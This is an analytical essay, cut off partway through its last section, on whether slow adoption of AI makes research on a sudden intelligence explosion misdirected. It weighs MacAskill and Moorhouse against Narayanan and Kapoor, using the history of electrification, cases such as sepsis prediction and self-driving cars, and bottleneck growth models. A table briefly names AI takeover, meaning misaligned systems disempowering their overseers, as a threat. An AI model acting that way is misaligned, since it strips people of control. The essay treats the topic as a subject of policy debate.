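# The objection that slow AI adoption makes research on a sudden intelligence explosion misdirected

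## The research agenda and the objection to it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability that begins once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea under that name in 1965. It depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that then build better ones themselves. If this happens quickly enough, AI goes from roughly human-level to far more capable in months or a few years. Writers on the subject call this a fast takeoff.

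The fast-takeoff agenda is research on AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should handle AI, that chooses its questions in the expectation that a sudden intelligence explosion will happen soon. Its critics argue that AI changes the world only as fast as people and institutions learn to use it, that such learning has taken decades with every comparable technology, and that research built around a sudden explosion therefore addresses the wrong questions. Many of these critics accept that AI models are improving fast but doubt that the world will change at the same speed.

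### A century in a decade

The clearest example of the agenda is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, which the research organisation Forethought published in March 2025. They argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. In that version, three months separate the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

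Technology would speed up, but people would still think, argue and hold elections at the old pace. If everything sped up equally, only the dates of events would change. To account for this difference in pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version of the exercise, in which technology advances as it did from 1925 to 2025 but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such a decade to come from three linked accelerations, in AI, technology and industry, beginning with the intelligence explosion. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while they estimate that the research effort AI could supply was growing at least 25-fold a year in early 2025. That estimate multiplies two yearly trends: a roughly tenfold fall in the cost of running a model of a given quality, and a roughly 2.5-fold rise in the computing power companies had for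 running models. While AI contributes little to research, even growth at that rate hardly changes the total. Once AI matches the human contribution, which they think is likely within two decades and possible well within one, almost all growth in the total comes from AI. They also see a roughly even chance that AI's improvements to its own algorithms would make progress accelerate further without extra hardware.

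A technology explosion would follow, because more research effort produces more technology, though with diminishing returns. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and those working in parallel duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a simple growth model and find that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise about 600-fold, close to one doubling a year. They then round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and multiply it by ten, to allow for laboratory equipment and slow experiments that thinking cannot replace. In their conservative scenario, training runs cannot get any larger and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Even so, once AI research effort matches that of humans, it grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which is a thousand times the 10,000-fold requirement. This result depends heavily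 on the tenfold allowance. They assume that enough extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, which many growth economists dispute.

The third acceleration is industrial. Human labour has always limited how fast factories could multiply. If AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all of it, factories could build more factories, robots and power plants, and output might double every few years or even every few months. Growth would start gradually because people would have to help build the first capable robots. Later, the new chips and power stations would feed back into AI.

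MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to advance much faster than particle physics and drug development. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill gives the example of an ideal trial of how early diet affects lifespan, which would take 70 years however clever the researchers were. He also expects governments to adopt AI much more slowly than private companies do, because of procurement rules and worries about data privacy.

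### The grand challenges and the reason to start now

An accelerated decade would force a series of decisions with large and lasting consequences. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the developments that would force these decisions "grand challenges" and group them under ten headings. They deliberately include more than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| Challenge | What MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind | Reason to start early |
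|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with goals at odds with human interests disempower the people in charge of them | Arrives early |
| Highly destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, much larger nuclear arsenals | Arrives early |
| Concentration of power | A ruler with a loyal automated army and bureaucracy no longer needs human supporters | Arrives early; chances close early |
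| Value lock-in | Surveillance and permanently loyal AI systems let a regime entrench its values | Chances close early |
| AI agents and digital minds | Liability for what AI agents do; the welfare and rights of AI systems that may be conscious | Chances close early |
| Space governance | One country or company claims resources beyond Earth before others can | Chances close early |
| New competitive pressures | Races reward whoever takes shortcuts on safety; blackmail becomes easier | Chances close early |
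| Epistemic disruption | AI persuades people of falsehoods, or makes them so wary that they ignore good arguments | Arrives early |
| Abundance | Enormous new wealth, with no guarantee that people will share it | |
| Unknown unknowns | Technologies and ideas that nobody has yet imagined | |

The last column records MacAskill and Moorhouse's answer to an objection from people who also take an intelligence explosion seriously. The objection supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is coming soon. If it is misaligned, it takes over and the other challenges stop mattering. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve them. Either way, work on anything except alignment looks like a waste. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Searching by hand for new drugs makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better, and they see limited value in preparing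 now for nanotechnology, which would probably come late.

Other challenges arrive before AI can help with them. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and later, wiser systems could not restore the balance of power because the group would control them. Some problems come later but can only be addressed early. Diplomats are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027; the last significant one stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and elected leaders stay in office for years. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of all of it, but whichever side developed superintelligence first would have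 no reason to sign.

They think the explosion is more likely than not to happen this century and may well begin within a decade, but they do not claim to know that it will happen. They also argue for preparing now as insurance, because much of the preparation would waste few resources if the explosion never came, and by the time the evidence is conclusive it will be too late to prepare.

These questions are unusual for policy research, and they follow from how MacAskill approaches his field, which he calls "AGI preparedness". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental work.) He told 80,000 Hours that researchers can model the decade after AI matches humans at crucial tasks and see what problems appear, or they can imagine a good future with advanced AI and work backwards to what could prevent it. Both methods start from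 the arrival of human-level AI rather than from a problem that present AI has caused. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction, do not share many of his views.

### From invention to diffusion

The critics' case depends on separating several things that everyday talk about AI progress treats as one. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) distinguish four processes. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that can do more than earlier ones. Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through an economy or society, including the changes people need to make in work and organisation to use it well.

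A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates the sequence with lawyers. Invention happens when a company trains a better language model, and innovation when another company builds a legal research tool on it. Adoption happens when a law firm buys the tool, whether its lawyers use it twice a year or all day. Diffusion happens when firms across the profession rely on such tools and have reorganized around them, for instance by deciding who checks the citations, what to charge for an hour's research that now takes a minute, and how junior lawyers will learn once a machine does the work they used to do. The model may improve several times while one firm is still making these decisions.

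### The objection, step by step

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold what they call the normal technology view. They expect AI to affect society profoundly, but over decades and through institutions, as electricity and the internet did. Their view leads to a three-premise argument against the fast-takeoff research agenda.

1. AI affects the world through its use across the economy and society, not through its capability as such.
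2. Such use spreads slowly, over decades.
3. The fast-takeoff agenda assumes that large effects follow soon after a jump in capability.
4. So the agenda asks the wrong questions.

*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), a follow-up essay by the same two authors, supports premise 1 by separating capability from power. It defines capability as a system's capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as its ability to change the environment. People decide how much power a system gets. In the authors' view, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on.

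Premise 2 rests on the steps that must follow invention. Companies must develop useful products, workers must learn to use them, organisations must change their routines, and legislators must settle the rules. More capable AI does not obviously remove these steps. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate published by Asterisk, Narayanan granted that AI could learn to handle unusual cases without programmers coding for each one. But he held that much of this learning has to take place inside real organisations doing real tasks, and that this sets the pace.

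As for premise 3, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the outlook behind the agenda into three claims. The first is that AI will probably automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years. The second is that the resulting loop will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans at virtually every mental task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. The objection is to the third claim, so it could succeed even if the first two were true. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in *AGI is not a milestone*, where they say they would expect innovation and diffusion to go at human speed even if research on AI methods sped up without limit.

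Both sides think that institutions move slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI's effects will also be slow, because they have to pass through institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse think much of the danger does not have to pass through anything so slow, and infer that institutions will be overwhelmed.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

"The wrong questions" can mean several things, and a critic may hold one without the others.

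The mildest version of the objection is that the agenda's problems may be real but are so far off that work on them now is premature. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present to the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Because they reject fast takeoff, they see no use in picturing what comes after a world in which people still control advanced AI. If that world comes about, they expect to be better placed to prepare for what follows.

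A stronger version of the objection holds that the agenda studies the wrong problems, and that decades of extra warning would not change this. On competition between the United States and China, for example, a researcher who expects a fast takeoff asks which country will build AGI first and what it could do with its lead. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that the decisive difference is how well each country spreads AI through its industries, which depends on factors such as cloud computing and workforce training. On this view, slow diffusion also brings different problems, including the inequality that earlier technologies produced in capitalist societies.

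The strongest version of the objection is that acting on the agenda's answers does harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be normal technology. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the harms they fear. A government that seriously tried to limit who can obtain powerful AI would have to license models and restrict those that anyone can download, and it might end up controlling which AI research people can publish.

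Slow diffusion alone could support the claim about timing. The claim about harm also needs evidence of the downsides of particular policies. The insurance argument does not answer the claim about harm, because it justifies only preparation that has minor downsides if the explosion does not happen.

### The decoupling reply and who holds what

AI capability can rise very fast inside a few companies that use their own systems for AI research, while the wider economy barely changes. Sudden danger can then come from those companies, or from the few people and governments with access to their systems, long before most of society uses them. On this decoupling reply, premise 2 is true, at least for the economy at large, but premise 1 is false because some of the largest effects require only a handful of actors to use AI.

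The most direct version of the reply comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written by its members, answers *AI as Normal Technology* thesis by thesis. The actors who matter most in their scenario are AI companies, the military, and the government, especially politicians and their staff. They argue that the usual obstacles to diffusion hardly apply to AI companies, which face little regulation and are unusually good at using AI. They also contest premise 2, arguing that the boldest users set the speed of adoption, rather than the most cautious.

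MacAskill and Moorhouse, like the AI Futures Project, expect an intelligence explosion. Williams says the wider outlook is common among people who work on AI safety and in the effective altruist movement. He describes Narayanan, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Séb Krier as responsible sceptics, who accept rapid progress in capability but doubt the rest of the outlook. Many growth economists have similar doubts, based on models in which the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Williams leans towards the sceptics, but he thinks their best arguments count against the predicted speed and scale of change, not its direction. He also thinks collective decisions should give heavy weight to the chance that the sceptics are wrong.

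Some people, such as the journalist Derek Thompson, accept part of the objection. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he agrees with them that AI will change the labour market slowly, but favours extraordinary government action against its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. In reply, they narrow their claim, writing that the argument from slow diffusion concerns the labour market. Their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, because an attacker does not need to wait for organisations to adopt anything. A year earlier, in *AGI is not a milestone*, they had made a related concession that recursive self-improvement might be possible and might have some sudden effects even if wide diffusion stayed slow. They also called for systems that would give early warning of it.

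## Evidence from past technologies and high-stakes uses

The objection's second premise is a forecast that the use of AI will spread over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor defend it in Part I of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They give a general account of what slows the spread of a technology, a comparison with electricity, and several cases of AI used where mistakes have serious consequences.

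### A speed limit at each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor look for what limits the speed of each of their four stages. Narayanan's slides on the essay list these limits roughly as follows, with examples from software.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies comparing people with and without the product | Products must work reliably, and the last stretch of development is hard |
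| Adoption | Individuals build simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and worry about safety |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

More research need not bring proportionately more progress at the invention stage. The number of machine-learning papers doubles in under two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the field's central ideas change any faster. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades and have now relied on a single design, the transformer, for most of the past decade. The essay cites Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more.

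Innovation is slow because a system that scores well on a test is still far from a useful product. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam. The exam mainly tests knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve well, and tests little of what lawyers do for clients. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, quotes the general rule Narayanan and Kapoor draw from this, that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble professional work. They also describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which a system that succeeds on most attempts can do very well on a benchmark and still be useless for booking flights.

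People adopt products cautiously where errors do serious damage. Regulators enforce some of this caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices. Diffusion can take even longer because it often requires many parties to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

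The later stages also supply information that the earlier ones need. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is in its employees' habits and is never written down, so models cannot train on it. Developers therefore learn how a product fails by watching people use it. AI would probably need experiments on people and institutions, from drug trials to economic policy, to produce new scientific or social knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies will not, and should not, let such experiments multiply quickly.

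Narayanan and Kapoor hold to their argument "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because the later stages have limits of their own. Suppose a technology needs two years of invention, three of product development, five of adoption and fifteen of reorganisation. Making invention instantaneous would shorten the total from 25 years to 23, provided the other three stages took as long as before. The guide explains that Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. For instance, a hospital's legal liability for a wrong diagnosis does not change when the diagnostic model gets better at writing its own code.

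The guide also says that anyone who shares this picture of cause and effect may find the thesis almost tautological, and that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change a reader's opinion of it. That may be fair for the bare claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI. But the claim that the later stages last "decades" could easily be wrong, and evidence for it has to come from cases in which people have already gone through those stages.

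### Electric motors in American factories

The historical comparison is the electrification of factories. The light bulb dates from 1879, yet around 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, takes these figures from a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. David wanted to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity, and argued that electricity had gone through a similar delay.

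*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) tracks total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which is output relative to the combined inputs of capital and labour. This measure grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Over that last period, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

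The delay had a lot to do with how factories used power. In a factory built for steam or water power, heavy shafts and belts carried power to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors often just added them to this equipment, so that each motor turned a section of shafting that drove a group of machines. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then do without the shafts and arrange the machines in the order materials moved through the plant. New factories needed only one storey and lighter walls. Managers could also alter one department without stopping all the others.

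Waiting was often sensible, because the old plants still worked and replacing them early did not pay. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper in real terms only after 1914–17. This required political changes that let the utilities largely escape regulation by individual towns. The labour market changed too, as war and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, which had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than ten years earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation of the 1920s surge and argue that it happened because these two largely independent developments coincided.

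The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor on an important point. By 1919 electricity supplied half of all factory power, but productivity had barely moved because owners had not yet reorganised their factories around the electric motor.

The electrification of factories is much weaker support for a forecast that AI adoption will take decades. A language model runs in a browser, so no one has to wait for a building to wear out before using it. Prices are also falling much faster, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, whereas factory owners waited decades for cheap power. Computers are a closer comparison, and their adoption also took time. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the IMF's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) points out that computing needed no new factories but did require organisations to reshape their administration. David later defended his comparison with further evidence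 against sceptics who saw little in common between electrification and computerisation. Old routines can evidently slow a technology's adoption even where there are no old buildings. But factory owners waited because scrapping a serviceable factory was expensive, and organisations may not have as strong a reason to put off changing a routine.

The electrical case also gives some support to research on a sudden intelligence explosion, because it shows that a society can wait a long time for a technology to matter and then have only a few years to adjust. Once the gains from electricity arrived, productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, and manufacturing productivity as a whole rose by about 76% in ten years.

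A few well-studied technologies can show what delays adoption, but they cannot provide a reliable average for how long the delay lasts. Economists call electricity a general purpose technology, meaning one with uses throughout the economy, and their lists of such technologies run from the waterwheel to the laser. David and Wright worry that the lists have become too long for history to contain so many separate revolutions, and they want each case studied in its own circumstances. An average would be especially unreliable for AI, which might do some of the reorganising of workplaces itself, as electric motors could not.

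### Prediction software, sepsis and self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's first evidence about AI itself comes from software that predicts how individuals will behave so that institutions can make decisions about them. *Against Predictive Optimization*, an earlier paper they wrote with others, collected about 50 uses of such software, including predicting crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of these systems use regression, a statistical technique many decades old, with a few hand-picked factors. More complex machine learning is rare, and none of the systems use transformers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion in these areas lags decades behind innovation. They think safety is a major reason, because testers cannot easily anticipate every situation an opaque model will face.

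The same paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, offers another possible explanation. It argues that predicting individual lives has basic limitations that no change of design can cure. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, the researchers report that all seven of their criticisms applied to each of the eight uses they examined closely, and they suspect that the whole category has similar flaws. If they are right, a court that keeps its old regression model may be giving up very little, and its choice would be poor evidence of how it would treat a much better new tool. The researchers also compiled their list to criticise a practice, so it is not a sample of how AI in general spreads.

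Epic, a medical-records company, developed a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. This is a good reason for institutions to be wary of models that have done well only in their developers' tests. But it is odd evidence that institutions actually are wary, because these hospitals had already deployed the tool.

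Self-driving cars fit the argument better. Narayanan and Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. In principle, a self-driving car improves in a similar loop, in which better software lets it drive in more realistic conditions and the data from those drives improves the software. But AlphaZero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone, while road tests can injure people. Each round of testing could therefore be only somewhat larger than the one before, and the process took more than two decades. Some faults also appear only in use. Second Thoughts reports that cars from Waymo, whose development work goes back about 20 years, once gathered in a parking lot at night and honked at one another incessantly.

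Narayanan also discusses radiology in his slides. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would obviously outdo them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan says the reason does not seem to be that anyone has identified a skill at which radiologists still beat AI. If he is right, weak software cannot explain the lack of change, which makes radiology a clearer example than sepsis prediction.

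In all these examples, errors are costly and institutions usually decide what gets used. Part I deliberately separates such highly consequential tasks from the rest, but this choice of examples limits the conclusion to places like courts, hospitals and public roads. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, accepts that diffusion will be slow in safety-critical fields but still argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact.

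### Whether the boldest users set the pace

The AI Futures Project made a similar complaint in July 2025. Its members argue that sepsis tools and crime predictors were central to debate in the 2010s because AI then had few other uses. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold long meetings, sign an expensive contract, connect the software to its systems and train its staff. But a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion on a treatment plan can type the plan in. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institutions deciding anything.

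Its example of boldness is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an untested update in July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours. The company briefly took it offline, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. This episode is hard to reconcile with a theory in which fear of small inaccuracies delays AI for decades.

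Doctors' use of chatbots is easier to reconcile with slow adoption. A doctor can check a plan with a chatbot while the hospital's staffing, records and liability stay the same, much as a factory could install a new motor and keep its old shafts and belts. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that many people who use AI use it for only a small part of their working time. The AI Futures Project answers that hours of use are a bad measure of importance. It cites press speculation in 2025 that the Trump administration had taken its tariff formula from a chatbot. The government denied this, but if it had been true, one short session would have affected trade across the world.

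Bold users can speed up adoption by everyone else if they take business from more cautious competitors. Second Thoughts suggests that these users could be start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that disregard the rules, as Uber disregarded taxi laws. This is plausible for software or marketing, where customers can switch at once. It seems less plausible in medicine or law, where licensing keeps out many would-be competitors. Bold users can also matter even if nobody follows them, as the decoupling reply holds. In the debate that Asterisk published, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, said that the most conservative users determine when AI will have replaced every last job, but that she was asking where the first explosive consequences might appear. She thought that illegitimate uses would be the least constrained by regulation.

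### Learning from less data

The other reply concerns the loop between use and improvement. The AI Futures Project argues that expecting this loop to take decades assumes that AI will never learn from much less data than it needs today. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some manage passably after ten or twenty hours. If self-driving software needs two decades, the reason may be that it learns inefficiently, which its developers can work on. The group makes the same argument about learning how society works. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a sufficiently efficient learner might discover a great deal from them without running any formal experiments.

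In Asterisk, Cotra suggested that developers might train a model through ten million attempts at various video games, after which it would need perhaps 10,000 examples of long real-world tasks, rather than ten million, to become a lawyer. Narayanan agreed that this would matter, and said that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his thesis. He would be most persuaded by a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that developers had produced mostly in a laboratory. He also said it would be a big shift if a general assistant that could send emails and book flights without special preparation appeared in 2025 or 2026. Progress in AI could therefore refute this part of the argument, unlike the near-tautology about deployment.

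Even a very efficient learner would still need time for safety testing, because proving that it can do something safely takes more evidence than learning to do so. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in N miles, a tester needs to observe about 3N miles of driving without one. For a standard of one death per hundred million miles, that means about 300 million miles without a death, however quickly the software learned to drive. A larger fleet can cover the distance sooner, and a good simulator might replace part of it if regulators trust the simulator.

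This means the speed limit has two parts. Better learning could remove much of the delay from collecting training data. The delay from demonstrating safety would remain wherever a regulator, an insurer or a cautious customer requires a demonstration, but it disappears where nobody does, as with Grok. Narayanan's own account in Asterisk supports this distinction. He attributed much of the difference between AI agents that work well and those that do not to how much harm their errors cause. Errors in an AI-written research report do little harm because a reader can check it, while errors by an agent that shops with someone's money are expensive.

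### From a test score to a prescription

Two medical developments from October 2026 suggest how far performance on a test still is from permission to treat patients. Microsoft's MAI-DxO is an AI system that simulates a panel of clinical experts to work through a case step by step, asking for information and ordering tests (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). In June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the system had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

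The newer study appeared in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026. The system scored 83% on complex cases and 80% on a separate set from emergency departments, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). General physicians, who could consult reference materials, scored 36% and 47%, according to Microsoft's announcement. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described the system as more than twice as accurate on the complex cases. The system's score had hardly changed since 2025, but its lead over doctors had roughly halved, so the size of the lead probably depends a good deal on which doctors take part and what they may look up. The study used simulated patients. As EconoTimes notes, the results do not establish what would happen to real patients, and Microsoft's next step is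 a study in a hospital.

In the same month, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (*Becker's Hospital Review*, 2026), the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient. From then on, the physician checks a weekly sample.

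The two systems do different jobs, so comparing them does not show how long any one technology takes to get from the laboratory to the clinic. The contrast is still what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. One system beats general physicians by a wide margin on some of the hardest published cases but has yet to go through the planned hospital study. The other has permission to prescribe for acne, where a mistake rarely does lasting harm. But Utah's stages depend on the number of patients treated rather than on time, and a popular service could treat 500 people within weeks. The state has also already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications. Under rules of this kind, caution slows adoption only for as long as it takes to collect the evidence, which may not be long for acne cream.

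## Economic models of bottlenecks in production

Many growth economists would expect slow change even if every firm adopted AI at once, because producing almost anything takes many steps. A step that AI cannot do limits the output of the whole process, however much the other steps improve. Economists call such a step a bottleneck or a weak link.

### Why automation has not sped up growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, first circulated in 2017 and treats AI as the latest stage of a process of automation that has gone on for at least 200 years. It starts from a model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which each production task uses labour until someone automates it, and machines afterwards. Output per person then grows at g/(1 − α) a year, where g is the rate of general technical progress and α is the share of the work that machines do. Growth is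 faster than g because extra output is invested in more machines, which raise output again. If g is 1%, automating a third of the work gives growth of 1.5%, and automating two thirds gives 3%.

This prediction does not fit history. Automation advanced throughout the twentieth century, but growth rates and the share of income going to the owners of capital stayed roughly constant for most of it. Aghion and colleagues explain this with Baumol's cost disease, an effect William Baumol observed in 1967. Industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while the share of slow-improving industries, including many services, grows. Growth therefore depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". With this effect in the model, an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow at a steady rate. The same effect can prevent an explosion of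 growth when AI automates research. Aghion and colleagues also allow that good ideas may run out. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) reproduces their comparison of AI to better fishermen, who do not change what is in the pond.

Charles Jones, one of the three, has since made weak links the centre of his work on AI. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises his argument. The underlying theory is called the O-ring model, after the rubber seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, although the rest of the shuttle worked. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the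 early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, though people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

### A worked example

Suppose that AI can do 80% of the work in an economy and makes that part A times as productive, while the other 20% stays as it was. Output, compared with a starting level of 1, is

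Y = (0.8 A^p + 0.2)^(1/p)

The exponent p equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the inputs are like engines and wheels, since a carmaker with a thousand engines and four wheels can finish only one car. When σ is above 1, they are more like butter and margarine, and plenty of one largely makes up for a shortage of the other.

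With an elasticity of 0.5, p is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.8/A + 0.2). A tenfold speed-up gives 1/0.28, or about 3.6 times the original output. As A grows, 0.8/A approaches zero, so output can never exceed 1/0.2, or 5 times the original.

| Elasticity | Output when A = 10 | Output when A = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | about 650 | none |

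Two people who agree on how good AI will become at 80% of the work can therefore disagree by a factor of more than 300 about its effect on output. At an elasticity of 0.3, nearly all the gain comes from the first tenfold speed-up. At 0.5, a further hundredfold speed-up still raises output from 3.6 to 4.98, but any speed-up beyond that adds almost nothing.

The ceiling also depends on AI remaining unable to do the other 20% of the work. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 1 divided by the share of work that AI cannot do, so it rises to 20 if that share falls to 5%, and to 100 if it falls to 1%. If AI can do everything, there is no ceiling at any elasticity. The example also assumes that all workers stay in their old jobs. If workers were spread evenly to begin with and everyone whose work AI took over could move into the remaining 20%, that work would have five times as much labour and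 the ceiling would rise from 5 to 25.

### How strong the weak links are

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. They have no direct measurement of it, so they infer it from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. One review of that literature finds a mean of 0.3, and two recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits, because firms can respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

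They also point out that if computing power could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became abundant. The share of American business income paid for computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. Computers became so cheap that businesses now spend a smaller share of their income on them despite using vastly more of them, as an elasticity below 1 would predict.

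In these models, even extreme automation can raise output by a small amount. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If AI made all the tasks now done by software infinitely productive, GDP would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does the same for all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by only 18 or 19%.

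These calculations assume that AI perfects some tasks and never learns any others. Those who expect explosive growth can accept a low elasticity but reject this assumption. Jones and Tonetti's full model does not make it either, since a machine can completely replace a worker in any single task once it is cheap enough. Jones and Tonetti attribute most past growth to such replacement. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no tasks beyond those that machines already did in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have occurred. The long-run outcome therefore depends on whether any tasks stay human permanently, and they consider three possibilities.

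- If some tasks, say 5%, can never be automated, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.
- If machines can do everything by some date, growth explodes.
- If the human share of tasks shrinks for ever without quite reaching zero, either result is possible.

Their examples of work that people will probably still do for several decades are running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building, and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Rewiring is on the list because robots are not yet dexterous enough. The kindergarten class may be there partly because parents want a person to run it. Better engineering could make robots dexterous enough to rewire buildings, but it would not by itself change what parents want.

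### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti simulate the years ahead under two scenarios. In one, AI continues the general history of automation, in which machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 percentage points a year.

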